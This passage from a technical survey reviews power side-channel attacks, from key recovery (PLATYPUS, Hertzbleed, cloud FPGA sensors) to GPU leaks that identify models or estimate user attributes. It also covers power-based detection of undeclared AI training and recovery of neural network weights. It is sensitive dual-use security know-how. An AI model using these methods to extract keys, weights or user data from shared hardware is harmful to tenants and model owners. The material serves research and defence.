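Some noise comes from the surroundings and the measuring equipment, and a better setup can reduce it. But much of the noise can come from the chip's own work. Standaert and colleagues use the term *algorithmic noise* for the power the chip consumes to process values that the attacker is not guessing.

Suppose a chip computes all 16 AES S-boxes at once and draws power in proportion to the total Hamming weight of their outputs. The Hamming weight of a random byte has a variance of 2. An attacker who guesses one key byte can predict one output, so the signal has a variance of 2 and the other 15 outputs add noise with a variance of 30. Even with a perfect meter, the SNR is only 2/30, or about 0.067, and by the rule of thumb the attack needs about 450 traces. A chip that handles one byte at a time would not have this noise. In general, if m similar blocks work independently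 and the attacker can predict one of them, the SNR is at most 1/(m − 1), so the number of traces needed grows roughly in proportion to m.

Nagpal points out that averaging repeated runs with the same inputs reduces only electrical or random noise, not this kind. The other 15 S-boxes would process the same bytes and draw the same power every time, so their contribution would remain in the average. It averages out only if their data varies between traces.

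Unlike electrical noise, algorithmic noise is predictable to someone who knows the data behind it. Komano, Shimizu and Kawamura used this in the DPA Contest. Once they had recovered one piece of the DES key, they took it into account when attacking the others. De Chérisey and colleagues report that this attack took 134 traces, compared with 267 and 272 for two other attacks on the first round.

### What a slow meter loses

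The data processing inequality also applies to the meter. A meter that reports one number for a stretch of time has already processed the signal by averaging it. The average is 15 watts whether a chip draws 10 watts and then 20, or 20 and then 10, for equal times. No software can distinguish the two cases using only the average.

The loss is severe for a value that affects the power only briefly. Suppose it affects one clock cycle out of N, and each cycle has equal, independent noise. Averaging over all N cycles divides the signal by N but the standard deviation of the noise by only √N, so the SNR falls by a factor of N. With a 100-cycle window, an SNR of 0.01 becomes 0.0001, and the minimum number of traces needed to recover an 8-bit key byte rises from about 1,100 to about 111,000. This is why Nagpal recommends at least one sample per clock cycle for attacks on keys.

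But averaging makes a lasting property easier to detect. If the property affects every cycle in the window in the same way, averaging preserves the signal and reduces the noise, so the SNR rises by a factor of N. That is why one reading every 100 milliseconds was enough for Bhalachandra and colleagues to tell constant matrices from random ones. A slow meter can show what kind of work a chip is doing, but it is poorly suited to reading a number that the chip handles for a few nanoseconds.

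### Detecting leakage and exploiting it

Someone who builds or certifies a chip often wants to know whether it leaks at all, without mounting every known attack. Cryptography Research proposed a standard *leakage test* for this, called Test Vector Leakage Assessment (TVLA). The tester keeps the key the same and records two groups of traces, one in which the chip encrypts the same plaintext every time and one in which it encrypts random plaintexts. For each moment in the trace, the tester computes

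t = (μ_f − μ_r) / √(σ_f²/N_f + σ_r²/N_r)

where μ, σ and N are the mean, standard deviation and number of traces for the fixed (f) and random (r) groups. This is the difference between the group averages, measured in standard errors. If t is above 4.5 or below −4.5, the tester concludes that the power at that moment depends on the data.

Chance alone produces a t value that large at a given sample only about 7 times in a million. The threshold has to be strict because a trace contains so many samples. Each trace in the first DPA Contest had 20,003, and if they were independent, a chip with no leakage would still cross the threshold somewhere in about one test in eight.

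Waszkiewicz (2026), in *Side-Channel Leakage Assessment of an FPGA-Based AES-256 Implementation Using TVLA*, ran this test on AES with a 256-bit key, following the standard ISO/IEC 17825. With 20,000 traces per configuration, t crossed the threshold at 84 points in the power measurements and at 10 in the electromagnetic ones. Waszkiewicz concluded that the implementation failed the standard and remained vulnerable to side-channel analysis. The test showed that the power and the electromagnetic field depended on the data, but it did not recover a key.

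The test cannot recover a key because it involves no guess about the key. Lecture slides from UCLouvain, a Belgian university, interpret a large t value only as "some data dependency detected". That dependency may be useless to an attacker. For example, a chip that leaks the plaintext while loading it will fail the test, because the plaintext differs between the two groups, but an attacker who already knows the plaintext learns nothing from the leak. The number of leaking points also doesn't measure how much an attacker could learn, since ten strong points could reveal more than 84 weak ones.

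The result also depends on the number of traces. With two groups of 10,000 traces, the test can detect a difference in means of about 0.064 standard deviations, and with larger groups it can detect smaller differences. So a failed test may reflect a leak that would take an attacker too many traces to exploit in practice.

A chip can also pass the test and still leak. Suppose its power depends on the Hamming weight of a byte, and the fixed plaintext produces a byte with a weight of 4. Random bytes also have an average weight of 4, so the two groups have the same mean and t stays near zero at that moment. A different fixed plaintext would probably reveal the leak. The test compares only averages, so it can miss leakage that changes only the spread of the readings. Such leakage can remain in chips that use masking.

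Kocher argued in 2005 that a tester can prove a product insecure by extracting its key, but that evidence of security is always less conclusive. Cryptography Research tested products for power analysis vulnerabilities without access to their designs. Most failed, and a pass showed only that those testers had not found a successful attack. Kocher wrote that there is no practical way to verify that a system leaks little enough if an attacker can observe thousands or millions of encryptions under one AES key. Even a thorough evaluation applies only to the version tested, because a chip's electrical behaviour can change significantly between revisions while its digital functions stay the same.

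## Reading power through software on shared cloud machines

The key recoveries described so far all needed a meter wired to the device or a probe held next to it. From 2018 on, researchers collected usable power traces without going near the machine. Power analysis had long seemed to threaten only smart cards and other small devices, because a customer who rents part of a server never touches it. The survey *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* distinguishes software interfaces, such as a processor's built-in energy counter, from remote channels, which turn differences in power into effects that are easier to observe from a distance, such as differences in running time.

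### The energy counter in Intel processors

Intel processors keep a running count of the energy they use so that they can hold their average power within set limits. Linux used to let programs read this count without administrator rights. In *PLATYPUS*, Lipp, Kogler and colleagues used it to recover cryptographic keys. Two earlier groups had tried to recover RSA keys from a processor's own power readings. One could only tell different keys apart, and the other concluded that the readings came too slowly.

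The energy count for the whole processor updates every millisecond and the count for its cores every 50 microseconds. One AES encryption takes well under a microsecond on a chip with built-in AES instructions, so a single encryption usually registered as zero. Lipp and colleagues therefore added up the energy of about 16 million encryptions for each reading, collected millions of readings, and applied correlation power analysis (CPA) to the last round of the cipher.

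The main target was a key inside an SGX enclave, a part of a program protected by Intel's form of confidential computing for processors. On a server processor with little other activity, the attack recovered all 16 bytes of the key from 2 million readings collected over 26 hours. Under more realistic conditions, it recovered 12 bytes from 16 million readings over 277 hours, and a search through all the possibilities for the other four took negligible time. An attack on a key in the Linux kernel recovered 15 of the 16 bytes from 4 million readings over 50 hours.

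These numbers are close to what the rule of thumb n ≈ 28/ρ² predicts. The number of bits that flip across all 16 bytes in the last round had a correlation of about 0.018 with the readings in the quiet setting and 0.0053 in the realistic one. If each byte contributes equally, the correlation for a single byte is a quarter of that, and the rule gives about 1.4 million and 15.8 million readings. The counter measures power very poorly, but the attack made up for this by taking many readings. The attack also needs a victim that will encrypt an enormous amount of fixed or known plaintext. In the 26-hour attack, the enclave processed more than 500 terabytes.

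An attacker who controls the operating system can also target an SGX enclave, which is meant to be protected even from the operating system. Lipp and colleagues made an enclave repeat single instructions until each one showed up in the processor's power readings. They then used simple power analysis (SPA) to read an RSA key from the sequence of instructions. The attack took 100 minutes and produced no errors, though the test key had a modulus of only 512 bits. They also tried repeating instructions to attack AES with correlation power analysis (CPA), but did not succeed.

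To reveal data, the counter also has to measure power use, not estimate it. On one older processor, it reported an estimate that the chip calculated, and Lipp and colleagues could distinguish types of instruction but not data values.

They told Intel in November 2019, and the findings became public a year later. An update to Linux then limited the counter to privileged users. Intel also changed its microcode, the low-level control software inside the processor. With this change, on machines with SGX switched on, the reported energy is less useful for telling apart runs of the same instruction on different data.

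### Power differences that become time differences

Blocking access to the power counter does not remove the leakage, because a modern processor also adjusts its clock frequency according to its power draw. It slows down when it reaches its power limit and speeds up when it has room to spare. Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues found in *Hertzbleed* that the frequency therefore depends on the data being processed. They tested a desktop processor with a 65-watt limit that shifted between 4.3 and 4.4 GHz under sustained load. It spent more time at the lower frequency when its registers held more 1s.

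A program can then take longer on some data than on other data, even though it runs the same instructions for the same number of cycles. Anyone who can time the program can detect the difference, even across a network. This undermines *constant-time* programming, the main defence against timing attacks since the 1990s, which means writing code whose cycle count does not depend on the secret.

The processor adjusts its frequency over milliseconds, or millions of cycles, so a single number in a computation has no visible effect. The team needed a target that would amplify a small difference, and found one in SIKE, a key-exchange scheme that was then a finalist in the US government's competition for cryptography that can withstand quantum computers. When SIKE received a certain kind of malicious message, a single bit of the secret key determined whether the decryption got stuck computing with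 zeros until it finished. Computing with zeros takes less power, so those decryptions ended sooner. By timing responses over a network, the team recovered the full key from Cloudflare's implementation in 36 hours and from Microsoft's in 89.

According to *Hertzbleed Attack*, the team's website, neither Intel nor AMD planned a microcode patch. Intel published guidance for programmers. Cloudflare and Microsoft added a check that rejects the malicious messages, which slowed that operation by 5% and 11% respectively. Turning off the feature that lets processors run above their base frequency would block the channel in most cases, but it slows everything else down, and the team does not recommend it. Mathematicians have since broken SIKE with an unrelated attack. In 2023 the same researchers extended Hertzbleed to two other cryptosystems and showed that a processor's frequency also leaks information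 about work on the graphics chip.

PLATYPUS and Hertzbleed each exploited the way a particular program handles its key. *Collide+Power* (Kogler, Juffinger and colleagues, 2023) targeted data of any kind. When an attacker's value and a victim's value pass through the same cache, a small fast memory inside the processor, the power draw depends partly on how many bits differ between them. The attacker can vary their own value and work out the victim's from the changes in power.

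In the faster version of the attack, the victim ran on the same core and used its secret constantly. This version leaked 4.82 bits an hour, so a 128-bit key would take about 27 hours. The slower version targeted data that the victim was not using at the time. It leaked 0.136 bits an hour in a favourable setting, but Kogler and colleagues estimated that a single bit would take more than a year in a realistic one, with slowdowns as the only signal. Attacks based on slowdowns needed 133 times as many samples as attacks that read the power directly. The chipmakers responded with advisories and guidelines, and SecurityWeek wrote that attackers were unlikely to use the attack in practice soon. Kogler and colleagues agreed that the slower version was not yet practical, but said that a faster way of pulling a victim's data into the cache would make it so.

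### Sensors inside a rented FPGA

Customers who rent an FPGA choose its circuits, and they can include a voltage sensor. Logic gates run slightly slower when the supply voltage dips, and the voltage dips when other circuits on the chip switch. A circuit that times a signal through a chain of gates therefore works as a power meter. In *An Inside Job* (2018), Schellenberg, Gnad and colleagues built such sensors from the FPGA's ordinary components and used them to recover a key from an encryption circuit. In *FPGA-Based Remote Power Side-Channel Attacks*, published the same year, Zhao and Suh also extracted a key from a neighbouring circuit.

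Most of this early work took place on development boards in the lab, but Glamočanin, Coulon and colleagues, in *Are Cloud FPGAs Really Vulnerable to Power Analysis Attacks?*, tried it on an FPGA rented from Amazon in 2019 or 2020. Their sensor took 96 million readings a second, or 12 for every clock cycle of the target AES circuit, but reported only five different values across all the traces. With 500,000 traces, CPA still recovered all 16 bytes of the key. They then repeated the experiment 30 times, restarting the rented machine before each attempt, which may have moved them to a different chip. They recovered the whole key in 42% of the attempts.

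The attack works on hardware in a real data centre, but Glamočanin and colleagues had put both circuits on the chip themselves, and the AES circuit signalled to the sensor when it started each encryption. Amazon wasn't dividing its FPGAs between customers at the time, so no customer could have attacked another this way. The researchers described sharing as a future scenario, in which cloud companies should not leave encryption circuits unprotected.

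### Power states in Intel's matrix unit

Intel's recent server processors include a matrix multiplication unit, called AMX, so that they can run AI models without a separate accelerator. To save energy, the processor cuts power to AMX in stages while it is idle, a technique called *power gating*. Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues discovered this undocumented behaviour and measured its effect on speed in *GATEBLEED* (2025). An AMX instruction takes about 50 clock cycles when the unit is fully powered and up to 20,000 when it has been idle for long enough. A program can therefore time one AMX instruction of its own to learn how recently another program on the same core used the unit, without any power readings.

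Power readings reveal something about models that do different amounts of work for different inputs. Some models stop early when they are confident of the answer. Others, called *mixture-of-experts* models, send each token through only a few of their alternative blocks, or experts. Kalyanapu and colleagues detected early exits in a small image classifier with 99.72% accuracy. They also guessed whether a given sentence had been in a language model's training data, which matters in privacy and copyright disputes, and were right 81% of the time. Models tend to be more confident on text they were trained on, so the amount of work they do gives a clue.

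Success depended heavily on how much the experts differed in number of layers. *GATEBLEED*, a shorter account of the same work by Kalyanapu, Asher and colleagues, reports that the attack always identified the right expert out of two when one had at least eight more layers than the other. Accuracy was 82% when the gap was four layers, 69% when it was three and 46%, no better than chance, when it was two. The researchers built the model for the experiment, trained it on only 784 sentences, and arranged for it to send training sentences mostly to the smaller expert. They call their figures for expert selection and training membership upper bounds. The attacker also has to share a core with the model and submit the sentence being tested, so the attack can reveal information about the training data but not about other users' prompts.

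Intel confirmed the findings, and Lenovo released a firmware update in June 2024 that deals with the slowest wake-up stages. The researchers' preferred fix, turning AMX off whenever the core switches to another program, would raise power use by 2% to 12%.

### Slices of a GPU

NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature divides one data-centre GPU into as many as seven slices. Each slice has its own computing units, cache and memory, so several tenants can share a card without competing for them. But the power sensor covers the whole card. In *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a process without administrator rights in a container that held one small slice of an A100. The process could read the power draw of the entire card, including the other slices.

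Fu and colleagues then tested what such readings reveal, though from an ordinary user account on the host machine and not from the container. The target was Granite-4.0-H-Tiny, a small mixture-of-experts model. As it reads, Granite keeps a *recurrent state*, a fixed-size numerical summary of the text so far. The researchers gave it comments by 60 invented people and tried to estimate each person's age from the card's power while the model processed unrelated public text. The state left by the earlier comments influences which experts the model uses for the new text, and the choice of experts affects how long the computation takes. The observer took a power reading every 20 milliseconds and used the readings only to time the computation, by detecting when it ended.

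The estimates were off by 7.8 years on average. Always guessing the median age of the people in the training data would have been off by 11.3 years, and an observer who could see directly which experts the model chose would have been off by 7.6. Almost all of the error therefore came from the weak link between those choices and age, and very little from the meter. The experiment used 672 recordings of 36 seconds each, and the measurements for one person took a little over five minutes.

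A second test was closer to a real service. The model kept everything it normally stores about a conversation, and a single user account both sent the public requests and read the power use. The average error was 9.6 years, only slightly better than 11.3.

Both tests greatly helped the observer, who knew the model, could make it repeat the same public request many times, and had reference conversations for comparison and calibration in the same session. In the first test, Fu and colleagues also removed the unused slice from the card, so no neighbour's work added to the reading. All the users were synthetic, and the second test reused the same 60. The observer got a rough estimate of one attribute and none of the text.

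NVIDIA had already recommended that operators turn off this telemetry on partitioned GPUs and in confidential computing, after other researchers used it to identify types of model. The container on Fu and colleagues' machine could still read the telemetry.

Slices could still leak information to each other if the power readings were turned off. In *Behind Bars* (2026), Gu, Levine and colleagues found a timing leak between slices of an H100, the generation after the A100. MIG gives each slice its own part of the main cache, which NVIDIA's documentation says mitigates cache side channels. But whenever a program starts a new task on the GPU, the chip issues a memory barrier, a command that keeps memory operations in order, and this slightly delays certain memory reads in every slice. A program in one slice can time its own reads to detect when its neighbour starts tasks.

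A language model starts many thousands of small tasks for one reply, in a pattern that depends on the model. Gu and colleagues used three seconds of timing data, sampled every 0.2 milliseconds, to identify which of 20 models was running, with an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 94%. For replies of 30 to 100 tokens from one small model, GPT-Neo 1.3B, they also worked out the exact length 97.4% of the time.

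The figures are for a model that handles one request at a time. When it handles several together, an observer sees a set of reply lengths but cannot reliably match them to prompts. The attack also worked on the H200, but not on the A100 and A30, where starting a task does not trigger a barrier. Gu and colleagues could not test the attack with confidential computing because NVIDIA had not yet released the software that combines it with MIG. They reported the problem to NVIDIA in June 2025 and published after a three-month embargo. They also note that a card's slices all share its connection to the main processor, a connection other researchers have used as a side channel.

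### What a slow sensor misses, and who can read it

The sensor on Amazon's FPGA took a reading about every 10 nanoseconds. The A100's power reading updated every 20 milliseconds, about two million times less often, and was a single figure for the whole card.

Such a reading can show when a job starts and ends, but because it is a slow average, it can't show the order of operations in between or any single activation or weight. It also can't show which user in a batch caused a change in power, or which slice did, unless the observer knows that the other slices are idle. Lipp and colleagues recovered individual key bytes through a slow counter, but they had the processor repeat the computation trillions of times with the same key. Neither of the two GPU studies recovered text or weights from the card's power or timing.

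In almost all of these attacks, the attacker is an ordinary program or a co-tenant. Each attack needed an opening that a vendor or host could in principle close, such as an energy counter that any program can read, a core that strangers share, or a power sensor that ignores the boundaries between slices. Intel's *Running Average Power Limit Energy Reporting*, its guidance on the energy counter, sorts the attacks by privilege, from one ordinary program spying on another to an attack on an SGX enclave. The Linux update blocks attackers without privileges, but an administrator can still read the counter directly, so Intel also had to change what the counter reports.

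The host's staff administer the machines that contain the sensors and can read power telemetry as part of ordinary operations. Restricting sensor access to administrators therefore protects tenants from each other but not from the host.

Administrator rights do not make a sensor any faster, though. A host employee who reads the A100's power through the same interface gets the same single figure for the whole card that the container got. The host does have more control over the conditions. It decides what else runs on the card, whereas a co-tenant cannot, and an attacker who controls the operating system can interfere with the victim's program, as in the 100-minute attack on RSA. For much finer readings, the insider would still need a probe on the board.

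## Telling what work an accelerator is doing

Even a slow power sensor can detect things that last for seconds or hours, such as the kind of work a chip is doing. Most of the recent evidence comes from research on verifying AI agreements. Some proposals would make developers register large training runs, or forbid runs above a certain size. An inspector would then have to tell whether a chip is training a model or serving one, without trusting the company that runs it. Like the inspector, an insider would infer the work from its physical effects. The insider may have it easier, because a tenant who trusts the host has no reason to disguise its training, as a company breaking an agreement would.

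### Why training has a rhythm

Engineers usually run a large training job in lockstep. Each accelerator computes on its own share of the data, all of them exchange results, and then the next step begins. Computation draws more power than the exchange, so the whole cluster's power rises and falls with each step. According to published measurements used in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), this cycle repeats about once a second, computation fills 55% to 80% of it, and power drops by about 30% during the exchange. The length of the cycle drifts because every step waits for the slowest chip. An overheating chip or a congested network link can slow a job for tens of seconds to hours.

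Serving many users normally produces no such shared rhythm. Requests arrive at different times and need replies of different lengths, and the software adds and removes them at every step, so the batch keeps changing. Separate servers also run independently. If the power use of N chips rises and falls together, their total power swings N times as much as one chip's. If the chips fluctuate independently, the ups and downs partly cancel, and the total fluctuates only about √N times as much as one chip's. For 10,000 chips, those factors are 10,000 and about 100.

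Serving sometimes has a regular power cycle too. Wang and colleagues, whose dataset of GPU power readings covers both training and serving, found one when a test kept a fixed number of requests running. The requests start together, finish at similar times and are replaced together. Each cycle lasts about as long as the average request, so its length depends largely on how many tokens the replies contain. Kimpson and colleagues expect that servers that only process prompts, and bulk jobs that nobody is waiting for, may also have a cycle like that of training.

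The cycle is much fainter on a single chip, which has no other chips to exchange data with. When Kimpson and colleagues trained a model on one A100 at full load, the chip's power varied by only a few watts around 370. Training still differs from serving in other ways. For a typical layer, the forward pass takes one matrix multiplication and the backward pass takes two, so training on a text takes about three times as much computation as reading it. Each step ends with an update to the weights, during which the chip draws less power, probably because it is waiting for memory.

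### Experiments on single chips

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used a current probe to make 930 five-second recordings of one NVIDIA H200, a data-centre GPU. The chip ran 17 open language models, with 4 to 21 billion weights, and 25 workloads unrelated to AI, such as sorting. The researchers taught a classifier, a program that learns categories from labelled examples, to label each recording as training, inference (running a finished model) or other work. It was right 97% of the time on models that were not among its examples, compared with 55% for always answering "training".

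The clearest sign of training was the update at the end of each step. Almost all of the variation in the current was below 20 kHz, which is slow for a chip. Accuracy stayed above 92% even when Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one reading in 256. Sampling speed matters far less here than in an attack on a key, because a training step on these models could take more than a second.

The experiment covered one card, and its "inference" consisted only of processing prompts, not generating replies. Gargiulo and Kulp also chose settings that ensured every training recording contained at least one complete update.

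Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, detected training without a probe by reading nine of the counters built into NVIDIA GPUs once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and the traffic to and from the card. Their dataset has 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, from a laptop chip to the data-centre B200, with up to eight cards working together. Their classifier told training from other work 98.2% of the time, and labelled 3.06% of the other work as training.

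Power was therefore only one of nine clues, and the result does not show what power alone would reveal at that speed. It still matters for the insider question, because a host's staff can read the same counters. Rahman and Tajdari describe a cloud company using the classifier to check what its tenants are running. But even a low error rate would produce many mistakes in a large building. If 1,000 GPUs were all serving models, a single check would wrongly label about 30 of them as training.

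The classifier also worked on types of GPU it had not been trained on. Rahman and Tajdari repeatedly left one type out of the training examples and tested the classifier on it, and accuracy was at least 99.4% each time. This required varied training examples. Classifiers trained on a single consumer card were often right less than half the time on data-centre cards.

A classifier has trouble with kinds of work that its examples do not cover. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp on new recordings of an H200. One labelled all of the prompt processing as training. The other mislabelled only 2.4% of it but missed one hidden training run entirely.

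Kimpson's own method uses no examples of training. The operator declares what the chip will do, which here was processing prompts, writing replies and sitting idle. The inspector records the chip doing that work and then watches for anything that looks different. In 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200, the method flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. Kimpson also ran it continuously over one day's recordings, which had 188 usable episodes of training during ordinary serving. It caught all of them, typically three seconds after they began, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

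The chip was serving for less than half an hour of those 8.8 hours and idle for the rest. The false alarm rate on a busy server is therefore very uncertain, and could be as high as about six an hour. The 99.9% also comes from recordings that Kimpson used while developing the method, all made with a single model with 168 million weights.

An alarm in this system means only that the chip did something the operator had not declared. Scientific computing set it off as reliably as training did. The results also depend on good reference recordings. When Kimpson left idle time out of the reference, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. Even the same workload on the same chip draws power slightly differently from one day to the next. With a reference made from about four minutes of serving on one day, the monitor flagged 11% of the rest of that run and 29% of the same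 kind of serving on other days.

An operator who disguises training can lower the detection rates in these studies, but the four disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested cut training speed by 28% to 69%.

### Measuring a whole building

Inspectors may not be able to put a probe on every card, so Kimpson, Baker and Graham asked whether one meter on a building's supply would be enough. They simulated the building's power use because companies keep real measurements private. In most of the simulations, one large job, either training or serving, took 90% of the peak AI load and ran alongside several small training and fine-tuning jobs. Their detector looks for a rhythm between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second and follows it as it drifts. With a false alarm rate of 1%, it caught at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings. A simpler test that looks for a fixed rhythm caught 98% when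 the rhythm was steady, but only 23% when it drifted by 0.4 cycles a second.

The meter can be ordinary, but it has to take at least two readings a second and average over no more than half a second. Averaging over a full second hides the training cycle, because the cycle also lasts about a second. Suppose a cluster repeatedly draws 100 units of power for 0.7 seconds and then 70 units for 0.3 seconds. Each one-second average is then 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 70 = 91, wherever in the cycle it starts. In the simulations, detection fell to 32% with one-second averaging.

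The simulated training is better supported than the simulated serving. The training model comes from earlier work by Ko and Zhu, who based it on published measurements and found that it resembled public power traces. The 1% false-alarm rate depends on the serving model, which Kimpson and colleagues built themselves and did not check against measurements. They also point out that the detector finds a regular cycle, whatever its cause. A looping scientific program could trigger it. The hardware itself might too, since the A100's own power management produced a ripple of 0.31 to 0.45 cycles a second whenever its load varied.

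An insider might also want to know how large a tenant's training run is. Total energy is a poor guide to that. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, treat power as

P = r × F + P₀

where F is the number of arithmetic operations per second, r is the energy each one costs, and P₀ is the power that goes on everything else. A meter shows P and none of the terms on the right. The cost r varies greatly. On an A100, Kimpson and colleagues measured 0.786 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for the cheapest operation, on 8-bit integers, and 19.5 for the most expensive, on 32-bit numbers. One joule therefore pays for about 1.3 trillion operations of one kind or 51 billion of the other.

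They then calculated how much extra computation could go unnoticed if an inspector knew the total energy, the declared work and its number format. The maximum was between 0.41 and 1.16 times what the chip could do in the period at the declared format. It can exceed 1 because chips do more operations per second in smaller formats. The lower figure comes from runs on a real A100, and the upper one from a worst-case calculation that no actual schedule may reach. The upper limit would fall to 0.059 if the inspector could also observe the chip's clock speed, repeat the declared work on other hardware and make some assumptions about the hidden work, but no deployable method can yet observe the clock speed in this way.

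Further upstream, power monitoring on the electricity grid can reveal that a site exists. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, estimates that a site with 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips draws about 26 kilowatts including cooling, as much as 20 American households. Such a site runs day and night, and in one sample of metered buildings averaging more than 50 kilowatts, only 0.8% had a load that steady. Utilities have long used similar clues to find cannabis farms and home cryptocurrency mines. Parshall concludes that a small site with its own meter would be easy to find, while one that shares a meter with a much larger customer would not be directly detectable. This matters to an inspector looking for undeclared chips but adds little for an insider, who already knows where the host's machines are.

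### Identifying the model

Researchers recovered the architecture of neural networks from physical side channels well before they turned to language models. In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2022), Maia and colleagues used the magnetic field around a GPU. In *DeepTheft* (2024), Gao and colleagues used energy counters that software can read. Much of this work concerned convolutional networks, an older design used mainly for images, rather than transformers, the design behind today's language models.

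Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *Energon*, found that transformers leave a more distinctive pattern. They began with a small translation model on a laptop GPU. Its first half, the encoder, reads the whole sentence at once, and its second half, the decoder, writes the translation one word at a time. Each new word gives the decoder more text to process, and the GPU's power draw climbed in steps. Models with more layers produced more steps. A convolutional network on the same chip drew a steady 27.5 watts.

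They then tested an A40, a data-centre GPU, using power and temperature readings available to any ordinary user of the card. They made 100 two-minute recordings of each model and trained a classifier to tell the models apart. The tests included eight public language models from four families, such as Google's T5, and eight public vision models from four companies. The table also gives the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer.

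| What the classifier had to identify | Options | Always guessing the commonest | Average accuracy | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family of a language model | 4 | 50% | 89% | 95.00% |
| Family of a vision model | 4 | 37.5% | 84.75% | 91.25% |
| Number of attention heads, within T5 | 4 | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| Number of layers, within Meta's language models | 2 | 50% | 100% | 100% |

Attention heads are parallel units within a layer that relate the words of a text to each other. The best figures come from the most favourable of five splits of the recordings into training and test sets, so the averages are the fairer summary. Other work on the same card made little difference. When Chaudhuri and colleagues ran large matrix multiplications alongside the model, the average for the language families was still 89.25%.

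The perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because the classifier only had to choose among models it had already seen. Some of these also differed considerably in size. The two Meta models have 12 and 24 layers in each half, and the larger has about twice as many weights. An observer can use this method to recognize a public model that a tenant has downloaded, but it would not directly reveal the design of a secret model that matches none of the examples. The models were also small (the language models had at most about three billion weights), and each ran on one card. Chaudhuri and colleagues did not test a service that spreads a model over many chips and mixes many users' requests, which would probably blur the steps.

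Knowing the architecture let the researchers build a substitute for one translation model with the same numbers of layers and attention heads, and its output closely matched the original's. They also built substitutes for two of Google's vision models and used them to design images that fooled the originals about 94% of the time on average. The design of the substitutes came from the power readings, but none of their weights did.

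These findings led NVIDIA to advise turning off telemetry on partitioned GPUs, which protects a tenant from other customers on the same card. An insider with access to the board could still measure the current from outside, as Gargiulo and Kulp did.

### The same operations on different data

All these methods rely on which operations a chip runs, in what order and for how long, so they give little reason to expect that an observer could tell apart two prompts of the same length. In one of Kimpson's tests, the monitor flagged a training run that discarded every update, and so never changed the weights, just as it flagged runs that kept their updates. Rahman and Tajdari count this insensitivity to content as an advantage, because an inspector could check for training without seeing a developer's data or weights.

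Chaudhuri and colleagues distinguished models that differed in size or design. They did not try to distinguish models with the same architecture but different weights, and no study in this section tried to recover a prompt, an activation or a weight.

The data do affect the power, however. When Kimpson, Baker and Graham changed only the numbers being multiplied, keeping the number format and memory access the same, the energy per operation varied by a factor of about 1.9. That roughly agrees with the 67% difference Bhalachandra and colleagues measured between constant and random matrices. This variation makes it harder to tell whether a chip is training, but an attacker who wants the weights or the text would have to start from it.

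## Recovering a neural network's weights and inputs

Some researchers have gone beyond identifying a workload. They have extracted weights from microcontrollers, FPGAs and small GPU modules, and words from a language model running on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap, credit-card-sized computer. None of these experiments used a data-centre GPU or TPU, and the most powerful chip tested was in a gaming card.

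### Why a weight can play the part of a key

A neural network begins by multiplying input numbers, which an attacker may know, by secret weights, much as AES begins by combining a known plaintext byte with a secret key byte. Each weight stays the same for every input, so an attacker can collect many traces that depend on it. A 16-bit weight has 65,536 possible values, few enough to try one by one. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) tested only the roughly 35,000 values between −5 and 5, because most trained weights fall in that range.

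The chip adds up the products as it goes. With inputs x₁, x₂ and x₃ and weights w₁, w₂ and w₃, the running total is

z₁ = w₁x₁
z₂ = z₁ + w₂x₂
z₃ = z₂ + w₃x₃

Each total contains only one weight that the attacker has not already found. The attacker can therefore recover w₁ from the power the chip draws when it handles z₁, then w₂ from z₂, and so on, using correlation power analysis (CPA) to pick the best candidate each time. Once the attacker has every weight in the first layer, they can calculate its activations, which are the inputs to the second layer, and repeat the process there.

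Multiplication, like the division in the attack on RSA, separates guesses less sharply than the AES S-box does. Suppose the weight is 3 and the known inputs are 5 and 7. The products are 15 and 21, or 1111 and 10101 in binary, with Hamming weights of 4 and 3. A guess of 2 gives 1010 and 1110, with Hamming weights of 2 and 3, so the first input rules it out. But a guess of 6 gives 11110 and 101010, which have the same Hamming weights as the true products. Doubling a binary number only shifts its digits, so an attacker cannot tell 3 from 6 by the Hamming weight of the product, whatever the input.

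Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026), in *Guess My Weight*, ran into a milder form of this problem on a microcontroller, a small processor used in appliances and sensors. They targeted one weight, 1.43, stored as a 32-bit floating-point number. This format records the power of two separately, so half or double the right value differs from it in only a few bits. They built templates from 50,000 traces of the same board running other weights, and 171 traces of the target were then enough to recover all 32 bits in 99% of trials. In one run, 7 traces ruled out the 1,024 nearest values, but it took 446 to rule out values such as a half or a quarter of the right one.

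The network had only 67 weights, and Fillo and colleagues recovered just the first. They chose it because the attacker directly controls the number that multiplies it. For a weight in a later layer, that number depends on all the weights before it.

### From microcontrollers to a GPU module

Weight recovery started on microcontrollers. *CSI NN* (Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, 2019) recovered the architecture and weights of small networks from chips running at 20 and 84 MHz. Other groups then attacked FPGAs. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (2026) describes one such attack on a systolic array, a grid of multiplying units like those in TPUs. When the grid handles many weights at once, the attacker must either predict their combined effect on power use or measure the units separately. AES hardware with 16 parallel S-boxes presents the same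 difficulty.

Judging by its full title, cited in *No TPU Left Behind* (2025), the 2025 attack TPUXtract, by Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, extracts hyperparameters, which are part of a network's architecture, rather than weights or inputs. It targeted an Edge TPU, a chip Google makes for small devices, not for its data centres.

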